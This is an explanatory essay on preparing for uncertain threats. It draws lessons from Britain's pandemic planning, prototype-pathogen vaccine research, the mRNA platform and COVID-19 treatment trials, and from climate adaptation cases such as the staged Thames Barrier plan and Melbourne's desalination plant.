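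Britain's planners prepared for the wrong virus and assumed that they could not stop it. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that the second mistake did far more damage. Hancock had an interest in blaming a plan he had inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it in place. But the evidence from SARS supports him. In 2005, the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation had controlled SARS outbreaks without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. If officials had planned to use these measures against influenza on a national scale, they could have used them against covid-19. A plan for one disease can have general value if it includes measures that work against others.

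Concentrating on influenza was defensible. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest predictable threat of this kind. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff could not realistically have planned for many different pandemics. She said the system relied on identifying useful response capabilities and adapting them quickly. But officials had worked out which capabilities they needed from an influenza scenario in which nobody tried to stop the virus, so they had not built large-scale testing or tracing.

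Spending followed the same pattern. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government's main funder of health research committed about £3.8 million to nine "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. The Tamiflu stockpile cost more than 100 times as much.

### Planning by route of transmission

On 25 March 2026, the British government published a new pandemic strategy. The part that covers all four nations, the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), lists five main routes by which a disease can spread:

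- respiratory, through the air or in droplets from coughs and sneezes
- oral, for example in food or water
- blood or sexual contact
- touch
- vectors, which are living carriers such as mosquitoes

All four governments have agreed to prepare for each of these. They also intend to maintain a broad range of equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that they can adapt to different diseases.

The UK government (2026) explains what this involves in a companion plan for England. Officials already have a draft response plan for respiratory diseases, and the health department is to adapt it for the other four routes. The government might have to control the insects that carry a disease, and it would have to find and remove the source of one that spreads in food or water. Protective equipment would differ too. Tracing infected people's contacts can work very well for a disease that spreads by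 touch but would need a different approach for one that spreads through sex.

The health department is also drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", due by March 2027, from which ministers could pick the powers that suit a particular disease. In 2020, officials based the emergency coronavirus law on an unpublished influenza bill, but that bill lacked some of the powers they needed. It had been prepared for a specific threat and turned out to be partly reusable, and the new bill is an attempt to make more of the preparation reusable.

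Planning by route of transmission works better than planning by named disease, partly because there are few routes. Hallett cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million viruses that scientists have not yet described, about 750,000 of which might be able to infect people. Nobody can write a plan for each of those viruses, but a health department can write one for each of five routes. The route also largely determines how to slow a disease down. Mosquito nets help against many infections that mosquitoes carry, but not against those that spread through coughing.

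The third reason is that doctors can often work out how a disease spreads before they identify the germ that causes it. In March 1983, American health officials used the pattern of who was falling ill to advise people at risk of AIDS to limit their sexual partners and not to donate blood. French scientists published the discovery of the virus, later named HIV, that May.

Planners need to know more than a disease's route of transmission. SARS and covid-19 are both caused by coronaviruses and both spread by the respiratory route. People with SARS were most infectious when they were already very ill, so health workers could find and isolate them in time. Many people with covid-19 pass it on before they have symptoms, or without ever having any. A plan based on route alone would have grouped the two diseases, although the measures that ended SARS could not by themselves contain covid-19.

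Hallett recommends preparing responses for diseases of varying severity, from those that kill 0.01% of people infected to those that kill 10% or more. Combining five routes of transmission with three levels of severity, and with whether people spread the disease before they feel ill, would give 30 scenarios. That is too many to plan for separately, but a ministry could check its equipment and laws against all of them.

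Doctors can also get the route wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that covid-19 was not airborne, but later changed its advice. A ministry that had prepared only for droplets and dirty hands would have bought disinfectant and neglected ventilation. Some diseases also spread by more than one route. Zika, for example, spreads through mosquitoes and sex.

So far, the new strategy is mostly a list of intentions, with many actions due by 2030. Its main worst-case scenario also looks familiar. It is a respiratory pandemic that would make half the population ill and kill 840,000 people if nobody acted to limit it. The difference from earlier planning should be in the other plans officials write alongside this scenario.

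### One virus for each family

Knowing how a disease spreads helps officials slow it, but doesn't help scientists design a vaccine. For vaccine design, scientists group viruses by family, since members of a family have similar structures and work in similar ways.

About 120 viruses are known to cause disease in people, and developing vaccines and drugs against all of them is not feasible. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) therefore picks a few representatives, called *prototype pathogens*, from each family that worries it. NIAID's *Pandemic Preparedness Research Approach* and the longer NIAID's *Pandemic Preparedness Plan* (2021) describe the work, which goes roughly as follows:

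1. Choose a virus that shares its important features with the rest of its family.
2. Find out how it enters cells, what its surface proteins look like and how the immune system responds to it.
3. Develop laboratory tests, and find animals in which the disease resembles the human one.
4. Design vaccines, drugs and antibodies, and take the promising ones through early safety trials in people.
5. When a dangerous relative appears, adapt the design to the new virus.

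NIAID considers Zika dangerous enough to study for its own sake but a poor prototype, because scientists would learn little from Zika vaccines and drugs about how to make them for related viruses. Lassa virus, however, might serve as a prototype for the arenaviruses, a family that also includes the Junin virus of Argentina. Research on a good prototype is both specific preparation for that virus and general preparation for its family.

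The best evidence for the approach comes from coronaviruses. A coronavirus enters a cell with the help of its spike protein, which has one shape before it meets a cell and snaps into another as it pulls the virus and the cell together. The antibodies that are best at preventing infection mostly recognise the first shape. But many of the spikes that scientists made in the laboratory snapped too early, and a vaccine made from those would have trained the immune system to recognise the wrong shape.

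Barney Graham of NIAID, the structural biologist Jason McLellan and their colleagues had already solved this problem for a protein of RSV, a virus that causes severe chest infections in babies. After MERS appeared in 2012, they turned to coronaviruses. In 2017, they reported replacing two neighbouring amino acids in the MERS spike with proline, which is unusually stiff. The two changes held the spike in its first shape, and mice vaccinated with it produced more of the antibodies that block infection. The same changes also stabilised the SARS spike.

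Scientists in China released the genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. The American team could see where the two prolines should go by comparing it with the genomes of related viruses. Within three days, NIAID and Moderna had settled on the sequence for a vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, which was 66 days after the genome's release. Pfizer and BioNTech used the same two changes in their vaccine.

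Both vaccines worked very well against the original forms of the virus. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,500 people, 8 vaccinated participants and 162 who received a placebo developed covid-19. The two groups were about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, the numbers were 11 and 185, for an efficacy of 94.1%.

It is harder to say how much of this success came from the two prolines. The vaccine from AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford lacked them and still had an efficacy of about 70% in its first large trials. CureVac's mRNA vaccine included them, but its efficacy was only about 48%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the trials used different doses and took place while different variants of the virus were spreading. But they show that the stabilised spike was neither necessary for a useful vaccine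 nor enough to guarantee an excellent one.

The Oxford team had already tested a MERS vaccine in people, using the MERS spike and the same harmless carrier virus as its COVID-19 vaccine. So at least two groups with different vaccine designs saved time by adapting work on a related virus.

### What the mRNA platform added

Scientists learned from studying MERS which protein to put in a vaccine. They still needed a fast way to make the vaccine, and messenger RNA (mRNA) provided one. mRNA carries the instructions for a protein from a cell's genes to the machinery that builds it. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for a piece of a virus, the recipient's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

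mRNA vaccine production is a *platform*, meaning that manufacturers can use much the same process for many products. To make a vaccine against a different virus, they change the mRNA sequence and keep most of the rest. They don't have to grow a dangerous virus or work out how to purify a new protein. This is why Moderna could start making trial doses within days of seeing a virus's genome.

The rapid development of mRNA vaccines in 2020 rested on decades of earlier work. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that scientists proposed the idea in 1989 and tested it in mice the following year. Progress was then slow, because mRNA breaks down easily, causes inflammation and can't enter cells unaided. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that replacing one of mRNA's chemical letters with a slightly different one reduced the inflammation and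 led cells to make more protein. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles to protect the mRNA and carry it into cells. The fats are neutral in the bloodstream, which limits their toxicity. They become positively charged in the acidic compartment where a cell first traps them, and the charge helps the mRNA escape into the rest of the cell.

Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna all used chemically modified mRNA. CureVac used unmodified mRNA and also had to use a lower dose, which may help explain its poor result.

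Xu and colleagues list several remaining weaknesses of the mRNA vaccine platform, including high production costs, poor stability and side effects that scientists do not fully understand, such as rare allergic reactions. Cells make the viral protein for only a few days to two weeks, so people often need boosters. Researchers are working on mRNA that copies itself inside the cell. In one experiment with influenza vaccines, a self-copying version produced a similar immune response at 1/64th of the dose, but the copying can set off unwanted inflammation. Progress on mRNA vaccines also depends on funding, and the US government cancelled many of its mRNA vaccine projects in 2025.

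A platform and a prototype make each other more useful. Moderna could have produced an mRNA vaccine just as quickly without the MERS research, but with less reason to trust the protein it encoded. Using mRNA, in turn, got the stabilised spike to volunteers sooner. Novavax used the stabilised spike in a more traditional protein vaccine, which also had an efficacy of about 90%, but the company took much longer to begin large-scale deliveries.

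### Two trials, prepared in different ways

Doctors also needed to know which existing drugs would help people already ill. In early 2020 they were trying dozens, often without comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones.

REMAP-CAP, the hospital network described earlier, was ready to study this question. Its founders had begun planning it in 2011 because researchers had started trials too late in the 2009 influenza pandemic. By January 2020, it was enrolling patients in 52 intensive care units in 13 countries.

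A *platform trial* is a trial that can add or drop treatments as it runs. REMAP-CAP is also adaptive. As results come in, a computer assigns more new patients to the treatments that seem to be working best, though each assignment is still partly random.

The founders had also written rules for a pandemic mode. Normally, the main measure of success was whether patients were alive after 90 days. In a pandemic, the researchers could use a faster measure: the number of days in the first three weeks that a patient was alive and did not need machines or drugs to support failing organs. They could also analyse pandemic patients separately and check the results more often. They switched to this mode in February 2020 and enrolled their first patients with covid-19 in March.

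RECOVERY, run from the University of Oxford, had no such head start. Its leaders wrote the protocol on March 10, 2020, and enrolled the first patient nine days later. They kept the trial simple. Staff filled in a short online form, a computer picked the treatment at random, and the researchers learned from National Health Service records whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

RECOVERY could start so fast because it used a research network that Britain had built for other purposes. The publicly funded National Institute for Health and Care Research already paid research nurses and other staff in hospitals throughout the country, and these staff knew how to ask patients for consent and handle trial drugs. The country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to concentrate on a few national trials, and more than 170 hospitals eventually joined RECOVERY. The network was a response capability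 in the sense used earlier, although most of its everyday work was on conditions such as cancer and heart disease.

The two trials tested many of the same treatments:

| Treatment | RECOVERY (hospital patients) | REMAP-CAP (intensive care patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids | Deaths fell from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators and from 26.2% to 23.3% among those receiving only oxygen; no benefit for the rest | 93% probability that a fixed course helped; trial stopped early |
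| Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug | Deaths fell from 35% to 31% | Deaths fell from 36% to 28% |
| Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug | No benefit | Worse outcomes |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV drug | No benefit | Worse outcomes |
| Blood plasma from recovered patients | No benefit | No benefit |

The most important result came from RECOVERY, the trial with less preparation. On June 16, 2020, its leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. They had compared 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 who did not. REMAP-CAP had been testing a similar steroid in pneumonia since before the pandemic, but had enrolled only about 400 covid-19 patients in its steroid comparison. Its researchers stopped the comparison after RECOVERY's announcement because they could no longer justify withholding steroids from anyone.

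REMAP-CAP was the first trial to find a clear benefit from tocilizumab, in the sickest patients, after several smaller trials had given disappointing or contradictory results. RECOVERY then confirmed the benefit in more than 4,000 people. The trials also did a great deal of good by ruling out treatments such as hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world had been giving to large numbers of patients.

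This comparison doesn't show that planning a trial in advance is pointless, because REMAP-CAP worked only in intensive care, where there are fewer patients, and its rules let it answer harder questions. But a trial needs patients as well as a protocol, and both trials depended on the same research staff, since most patients in REMAP-CAP's tocilizumab comparison were also British. A country without research nurses would have struggled to use even a well-written hibernated study, while a country that had the nurses but no study could write one in a little over a week, as RECOVERY's leaders showed.

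### How much depended on a familiar virus

Covid-19 was in some ways an easy test for vaccine researchers. Until late 2002, doctors knew human coronaviruses mainly as a cause of colds. SARS and then MERS gave scientists a reason to study the family, and in 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization listed both diseases among its priorities for research. If covid-19 had appeared in 2001, researchers would have had no stabilised spike protein to copy and no mRNA platform ready to deliver it.

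The past gives some support for preparing for known virus families. Hallett's list of major epidemics and pandemics includes seven outbreaks since 1900 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Influenza viruses caused five, a coronavirus caused one, and HIV caused the other. HIV is an exception because its family, the retroviruses, had no known human member until 1980, a year before doctors described AIDS. The disease has since killed about 40 million people.

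Even long study of a virus family may not produce a vaccine. The UK government cites HIV, which still has no vaccine or widely usable cure after more than 40 years of research, to explain why it can't count on a vaccine to end every pandemic. HIV changes quickly, hides in the body's own cells and masks its surface proteins. An mRNA vaccine can deliver whatever protein scientists choose, but they have yet to find one that protects people against HIV.

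Evidence from related viruses can also mislead researchers. Doctors tried lopinavir–ritonavir against covid-19 partly because it had seemed promising against SARS and MERS, but it did not work. Researchers can use knowledge of a virus family to choose candidate drugs, but they still need trials to find out which ones work.

If a virus came from a neglected family, the main problem would be delay. Five years passed between the appearance of MERS and the publication of its stabilised spike. If researchers began such work only after an outbreak started, they would need years and might have only weeks of warning. A larger effort or better software for predicting protein shapes could shorten the work, but animal tests and human trials would still take months. With the prototype approach, researchers do the slow part early. However, it only covers families that somebody has chosen, and NIAID restricts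 its plan to viruses, although it acknowledges that other germs could cause an emergency.

NIAID also funds research on treatments that might work against many viruses. Some are drugs that attack features several viruses share. Others are meant to temporarily strengthen the body's general defences until a vaccine is ready. The best-known candidate of the second kind is BCG, an old tuberculosis vaccine that seems to protect some infants against other infections. In an international trial of nearly 4,000 health workers, BCG did not reduce the risk of covid-19. This result is discouraging for the approach, but it is weak evidence about newer candidates.

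The treatment trials depended less on the virus family. Steroids and tocilizumab calm the immune system, which does much of the damage in severe covid-19, and neither attacks the virus. A trial network can be ready for many diseases, and REMAP-CAP could have tested these drugs in a lung disease caused by a completely unknown virus. But the results might have been different, since each finding may apply to only one disease. Earlier studies had linked steroids to more deaths in severe influenza, although doctors tend to give steroids to the sickest patients, which makes such studies hard to interpret.

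### Defences that ignore the pathogen's identity

Some measures don't depend on knowing what the germ is. Masks and air filters catch particles whether they contain influenza, a coronavirus or something new, and some sequencing methods read all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for a particular virus. In principle these are the most general preparations, but so far the evidence for them is uneven.

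The largest trial of masks covered about 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Researchers gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them, which raised the share wearing masks from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic covid-19 cases fell by about 9%. The effect on someone who always wears a good mask could be much larger, since most people in the villages still didn't wear one. Another trial compared ordinary medical masks with close-fitting respirators among about 1,000 health workers in four countries. Around one in ten workers in each group caught covid-19, but the trial was too small to rule out an important difference, and the workers could have caught the disease at home.

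Laboratory tests leave little doubt that respirators filter out small particles, but it is less clear how many infections they prevent when people wear them for part of the day, sometimes incorrectly. For a government deciding what to stockpile, training and fitting may therefore matter as much as the number of respirators.

The evidence that cleaner air removes germs is also stronger than the evidence that it prevents illness. On a covid-19 ward in Cambridge, researchers found the virus in the air on all five days of testing before they switched on an air filter, and on none of the five days while it was running. In a trial in four Australian care homes, lamps that kill germs with ultraviolet light did not clearly reduce respiratory infections on the main measure, though a further analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Residents also met visitors and staff in rooms without lamps, where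 they could still catch infections. Cleaner air should reduce colds and influenza every winter, so a building's owner need not wait for a pandemic to benefit.

In January 2020, Chinese scientists used broad sequencing to identify the new coronavirus. They read all the genetic material in fluid from the lungs of a patient in Wuhan, so they did not need to guess which family the virus belonged to. The method is also useful in routine care, though it misses many infections. A hospital laboratory in San Francisco used it on more than 4,800 samples over seven years, mostly spinal fluid from patients with suspected brain infections. It detected about 63% of the infections that doctors eventually confirmed. Among patients whose records the researchers examined closely, it alone detected 48 of 220 infections.

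The UK government plans to expand a similar programme from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, and hopes to detect new diseases in hours instead of days. But someone has to sample the right patient to spot an outbreak early. The doctors in Wuhan did so because they noticed an unusual cluster of pneumonia. A new virus that at first caused only mild coughs could spread widely before anyone in a hospital sequenced it.

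Masks, filters and lamps can work against a germ nobody has identified, but only if it spreads through the air. They would have done nothing against HIV, and would do little against a disease that mosquitoes carry. Sequencing can detect a germ however it spreads, but only if the germ has genes. Mad cow disease comes from a misshapen protein, which has no genes, so even the broadest sequencing would have missed it. British vets first identified the disease in 1986 and traced it to cattle feed that contained the remains of other animals. The government banned such feed for cattle and sheep in 1988, while scientists were still arguing about what the infectious agent was.

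## Building in stages, as in climate adaptation

Vaccine researchers do the slow part of their work early because they may have only weeks once an outbreak begins. Climate planners usually have decades, but much of what they build also has to last for decades. According to GIZ (2024), Germany's development agency, engineers designed the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that protects London from storm tides, to last 60 years, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. London now plans to rely on it until 2070. Planners who cannot predict the climate that far ahead can build part of a defence, observe how the climate changes, and build the rest later. This works only if the first part leaves room for the rest and someone starts the later work in time.

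### Five strategies for an uncertain climate

In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte argues against designing infrastructure for the climate that one model projects. He sees good reasons to think builders will not soon get the climate information they need, and examines five kinds of strategy that depend on it less.

Bangladesh's cyclone warnings are a no-regret measure. Cyclones already strike the country, so warnings save lives whether or not climate change makes the storms worse. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. By 2007, Bangladesh had built shelters and trained thousands of volunteers to pass on warnings, and a very strong cyclone that year killed about 3,400. The two storms differed in other ways, so these preparations may not explain the whole drop in deaths.

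Other strategies are reversible. Dutch authorities reserve land beside rivers so that they can widen the rivers later, as Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues describe in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (2017). If widening proves unnecessary, they can release the land for building, which is easier than removing a housing estate to make room for a river.

A safety margin makes sense when extra capacity costs little during construction and a lot to add afterwards. Hallegatte gives the example of Copenhagen's drains, which engineers sized for 70% more run-off than the city then had, though they had no precise forecast. Laying a wider pipe adds little to the bill while the trench is already open, but digging up the street again is expensive.

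Institutional measures change what people do instead of what they build. California requires its larger urban water suppliers to check every five years whether they will have enough water for the next 20 years. These checks cost far less than a reservoir, and each new plan can use newer climate data.

Planners can also make shorter commitments. Under national policy, councils on eroding stretches of the English coast should limit how long a new building may stand where the risk would otherwise become unacceptable. A council that permits a holiday chalet for 20 years has to judge where the cliff edge will be then, whereas for a brick house it might have to look a century ahead.

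All five strategies have drawbacks. Nobody can live on reserved land, a chalet is worth less than a house, and a water supplier can write a plan and then ignore it. Hallegatte also urges planners to consider side effects. Air conditioning, for example, protects people from heat, but it adds to warming if the electricity comes from fossil fuels.

### Pricing an option: two sea walls

Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* mentions a sea wall with larger foundations than it needs at first, so that engineers can raise it later instead of replacing it. Whether the larger foundations are worth the money depends on how likely the town behind it is to need a higher wall.

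Suppose a town can build a plain wall for £60 million now and raise it in 30 years for £110 million. A wall with wider foundations would cost £70 million now and £50 million to raise. By spending an extra £10 million today, the town would save £60 million later if the wall needs raising.

Money spent in 30 years counts for less than money spent today, because the town could invest it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3% a year, £1 grows to 1.03³⁰ = £2.43 in 30 years, so the town should divide the later costs by 2.43. If p is the probability that it will need to raise the wall, the expected costs in millions of pounds are:

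Plain wall: 60 + (110 ÷ 2.43)p = 60 + 45.3p

Wider foundations: 70 + (50 ÷ 2.43)p = 70 + 20.6p

The foundations cost £10 million and reduce expected later costs by £24.7 million × p, so they are worth building if p is more than 10 ÷ 24.7, or about 40%. At a probability of 60% they save the town £4.8 million on average, and at 20% they lose it £5.1 million. As with the village's rescue boat, councillors need only agree on whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

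The threshold depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% the foundations pay if p exceeds 22%, and at 5% only if it exceeds 72%. The threshold also depends on timing. If the town would not need to raise the wall for 60 years, p would have to be about 98% at a 3% discount rate. Preparing for a distant need is therefore rarely worth much unless the preparation is very cheap.

Building the higher wall at once, at a cost of, say, £100 million, would be a poor choice even if the town were sure to need the height in 30 years, because the wider foundations and the later raising together cost only £90.6 million in today's terms. However, this calculation assumes that the town will notice when it needs a higher wall, and will have the money and time to build it before the sea comes over the old one.

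### How adaptive pathways work

*Adaptive pathways* planning extends this idea to a series of measures. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to the Netherlands, where new climate scenarios had forced officials to revise their existing plans. Researchers wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios, so they began to ask how much the sea could rise before a defence stopped working. They could answer that question without knowing when it would happen.

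A planner working this way takes four main steps:

1. Find the condition at which the present measure stops working. A town's engineers might calculate that its wall gives enough protection until the sea has risen 50 centimetres.
2. Map what could follow. The town might raise the wall, build a barrier across the river mouth or move back from the shore. Some of these steps lead on to others, and some rule others out. Planners often draw the result like a metro map, with stations where they can change lines.
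3. Choose signposts, such as the average sea level at the town's tide gauge, and decide who will check them and how often.
4. Count back from the failure point to allow for the lead time, and begin the next measure by then.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the next defence takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during the work, so the town has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year it has to start at 30. The safe rule is:

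starting level = failure level − (fastest plausible yearly rise × lead time)

If the sea is rising at the faster rate, a town that waits for a rise of 40 centimetres before starting its new defence will have only ten years left and will finish the defence ten years late.

Robust Decision Making, the method analysts used in Lima, compares whole plans across many futures. Pathways planners focus on the order and timing of measures, and the two methods work well together.

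### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood plan was one of the first to use adaptive pathways on a large scale. The Environment Agency, which manages much of England's flood protection, drew it up in the 2000s, and the government approved it in 2012. The defences now protect about 1.4 million people and £321 billion worth of homes.

Downstream of the Thames Barrier, high walls and embankments keep out ordinary high tides and storm tides. Upstream, the walls are lower, and the agency closes the barrier when it expects the water to come over them.

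The planners first assumed that extreme water levels might rise by as much as 4.2 metres by 2100. Reeder, who worked on the plan at the agency, and Ranger explain that an improved version of the present barrier could cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. Beyond that, London might need a barrage, a permanent structure across the river. If levels rose by the most likely amount, about 90 centimetres, a barrage would have been a huge waste. But an improved barrier would have failed if they rose by the full 4.2 metres.

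The planners therefore put off the choice. They found that they could extend the life of the existing system at a reasonable cost by raising other defences. When scientists later reduced the worst-case estimate to 2.7 metres, the planners did not have to change any of their near-term recommendations. A plan to start building a barrage immediately would have looked much worse after that revision.

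The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century. The agency could upgrade the present barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to store flood water. It could build a new one at either of two places downstream, with either one set of gates or two sets and locks for ships. Or it could add locks and a second set of gates to the present barrier. The agency cannot justify the cost of double gates at the rate of sea-level rise it now expects, but thinks London will need them by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

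#### The trigger

The most informative signpost is how often the barrier closes. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that it can close an average of at most 50 times a year if there is to be enough time for maintenance. Raising the walls upstream lets the agency leave the gates open on more high tides, so the number of closures determines when the agency has to raise them.

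The number of closures varies widely from year to year. In the winter of 2013–14, the agency closed the barrier 50 times, mostly to make room for flood water coming down the river. That winter did not breach the limit, which applies to the average, so the agency can't simply wait for a total of 50. Brand and Haigh describe a computer model that simulates many combinations of sea level, tides, storms and river flow to estimate when the average will reach the limit. The agency plans to stop closing the gates for smaller river floods. This will preserve the barrier but increase the risk of flooding in parts of west London, where the agency intends to work with residents on other protection.

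#### What the reviews changed

The agency checks its signposts every five years and updates the plan about every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
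| Raise defences upstream | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose what will follow the present barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Brand and Haigh attribute the new date for the upstream walls to newer climate data and to long tidal cycles, which make closures more frequent in some years than in others. The barrier decision moved because the planners had underestimated their lead times. The agency still expected to need the new structure in 2070, but it allowed 30 years between decision and completion instead of 20, to give more time for planning and approval.

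The revision also reopened some choices. The planners had rejected flood storage because of earlier modelling, and the 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, near Dartford. By 2023, the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, and the agency decided to keep them all open, including storage. It still doubts whether flood forecasts are reliable enough for storage to work.

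Keeping options open takes up land, because the agency needs rights to the sites for every option until it chooses. Its two search areas for a new barrier cover four and seven square kilometres of an estuary where land is in great demand. It has also intervened in planning applications near the present barrier, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site.

#### A shorter deadline

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the agency think London may need to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060. The published plan still assumes it will be replaced in 2070. The agency has used the gates more than it expected. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that this extra use is making the structure deteriorate faster.

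GIZ gives the lead time for a major change to London's defences as 20 to 30 years. If it is 30 years, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020. If it is 20 years, the deadlines are 2040 and 2030. The agency already intends to reassess all the options by 2030 and could choose then, but if London needs the barrier by 2050 and the lead time is 30 years, the deadline has already passed.

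The Environment Agency had some warning of the trouble. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* lists the findings of a 2021 review, including faster deterioration of the defences and a need to better understand how to manage the barrier's closures. The agency was monitoring the right things, and in 2023 it moved the decision to 2040. It may now have to move the decision again before it has chosen anything.

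### Signposts that take decades to read

Sea level is a fairly good signpost because it follows a trend, so a faster rise shows up in the records long before water comes over the walls. In the Thames Estuary, sea level rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 millimetres a year over the whole period since 1911, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

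Many other hazards give no such signal. The Netherlands has its own staged plan for floods and drought, the Delta Programme, and a Signal Group of research institutes that watches for signs that the plan should change. Bloemen and colleagues report that peak flows in Dutch rivers vary so much from year to year that detecting a trend might take 30 to 40 years of measurements, even with rapid climate change. If the next defence takes 20 years to build, a government that waits for statistical proof could be 50 years behind. Researchers have looked for an indicator that changes sooner, and have suggested low summer flow in the Rhine as an early sign of higher peaks.

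Dutch officials planning for fresh water wanted to work out when to start the next set of measures. They put the work on hold because the government's goals were too vague to determine when the present measures would be failing. A signpost requires an agreed standard as well as a good measurement. The Thames planners had such a standard, which was to protect central London against at least a 1-in-1,000-year storm tide.

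Some measures need hardly any signposts. The Dutch protect their coast partly by adding sand offshore, which weakens the waves. They can adjust the amount each year as the sea rises, so they don't have to time one large decision.

### Melbourne's desalination plant

In 2007, after a decade of drought, Melbourne's reservoirs were less than a third full. Victoria's state government decided to build a desalination plant that could supply 150 billion litres of water a year, about a third of what the city used. It cost about A$3.5 billion. Heavy rain ended the drought in 2010, and when builders finished the plant in December 2012, the reservoirs were about 80% full.

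The plant then stood idle until March 2017. Under a contract that runs until 2039, the government pays the owners roughly A$600 million a year even if it orders no water, so four idle years cost about A$2.4 billion. The government later ordered 125 billion litres for each of the three years from mid-2019, little or nothing for the next few years, which were wet, and 50 billion litres for 2025–26 after another dry spell. Melbourne had also grown by more than a million people since the decision.

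There is a strong case for calling the plant insurance. In 2006, less water flowed into the reservoirs than in any earlier year on record, and nobody knew when the drought would end. The plant took more than five years from decision to completion, so the government couldn't safely wait until the reservoirs were nearly empty.

But people can pay too much for insurance. In 2011, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, used an illustrative model to estimate that building large desalination plants in Melbourne and Perth before using cheaper sources of water could cost the two cities A$3.1 billion to A$4.2 billion over 20 years. The estimate depended on the model's assumptions. For Melbourne's plant, Victoria could instead have bought a site, obtained the permits and completed a design early in the drought, then begun construction only if the reservoirs fell to a set level.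 It could also have started with a smaller plant and left room to expand.

Insuring Melbourne against drought was reasonable, but buying so much capacity at once, late in a drought and under a contract with large fixed payments, was an expensive mistake. Neither the plant's idle years nor its later use shows whether the original choice was right. Melbourne would have needed all of the plant's water if the drought had lasted until 2013, but a smaller plant might have supplied much of the water the city later used.

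### Does flexibility excuse delay?

An official who wants to avoid an unpopular expense can describe delaying it as flexibility. Reeder and Ranger acknowledge this danger and note that postponing a sea defence can leave people exposed to storms or require costly repairs to old structures. In the Thames plan, the phase from 2010 to 2035 consists of maintenance and planning, and the agency doesn't expect the main work on the walls until after that.

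Waiting is easiest to defend when planners expect to learn something that could change their choice and people are safe in the meantime. Both were true of the Thames Barrier in 2012. The case for waiting is weaker for the walls, because the agency has already worked out how high they must be and says those heights will stay the same even if the deadlines move. Postponing the walls saves money for a while, but planners would learn little from it about what to build.

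Meeting a deadline also requires funding. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, so councils, companies and private landowners have to carry out much of the work. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that the plan would cost an estimated £16 billion and had a funding gap. The Environment Agency promised to publish a strategy by 2025 for closing the gap, including a proposal for funding a new barrier. The barrier alone may now cost at least £20 billion, according to the IET's account of the Financial Times report. The Dutch parliament, by contrast, accepted the Delta Programme's proposals with a budget of €17 billion up to 2028.

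Even measures that clearly pay for themselves may have to wait for funding. Bloemen and colleagues report that the Environment Agency aimed for benefits of nearly eight times the cost across its flood programme because money was short. A no-regret measure that returned twice its cost could therefore have been passed over year after year for measures with higher returns.

### Lock-in

*Lock-in* occurs when an earlier choice makes later alternatives very expensive or impossible. Hallegatte illustrates it with Paris, where planners in 2010 could either adapt the city's buildings to a hotter climate or wait until 2025 for better information. Adapting would waste money if the heat never came, while waiting would lead to higher energy bills, less comfortable homes and a large rebuilding programme if it did. Construction would also continue during the wait, adding more buildings designed for the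 old climate.

Flood defences can cause lock-in too. People build homes and offices behind a wall because it makes the land safe, and the more they build, the harder it is for the city to give up any land. Raising the wall can be a sensible response to the last few decades of sea-level rise each time and still leave the city with fewer alternatives.

The Thames planners put the limit of their approach at about 5 metres of sea-level rise, beyond which London might have to give up some land. Hall, Harvey and Manning, in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, looked ahead as far as 2300 and found two points at which the city would need a different kind of defence. At the first, it would need pumps to drain the Thames as well as a movable barrier. At the second, it would have to close the barrier permanently and pump the river's whole flow into the sea.

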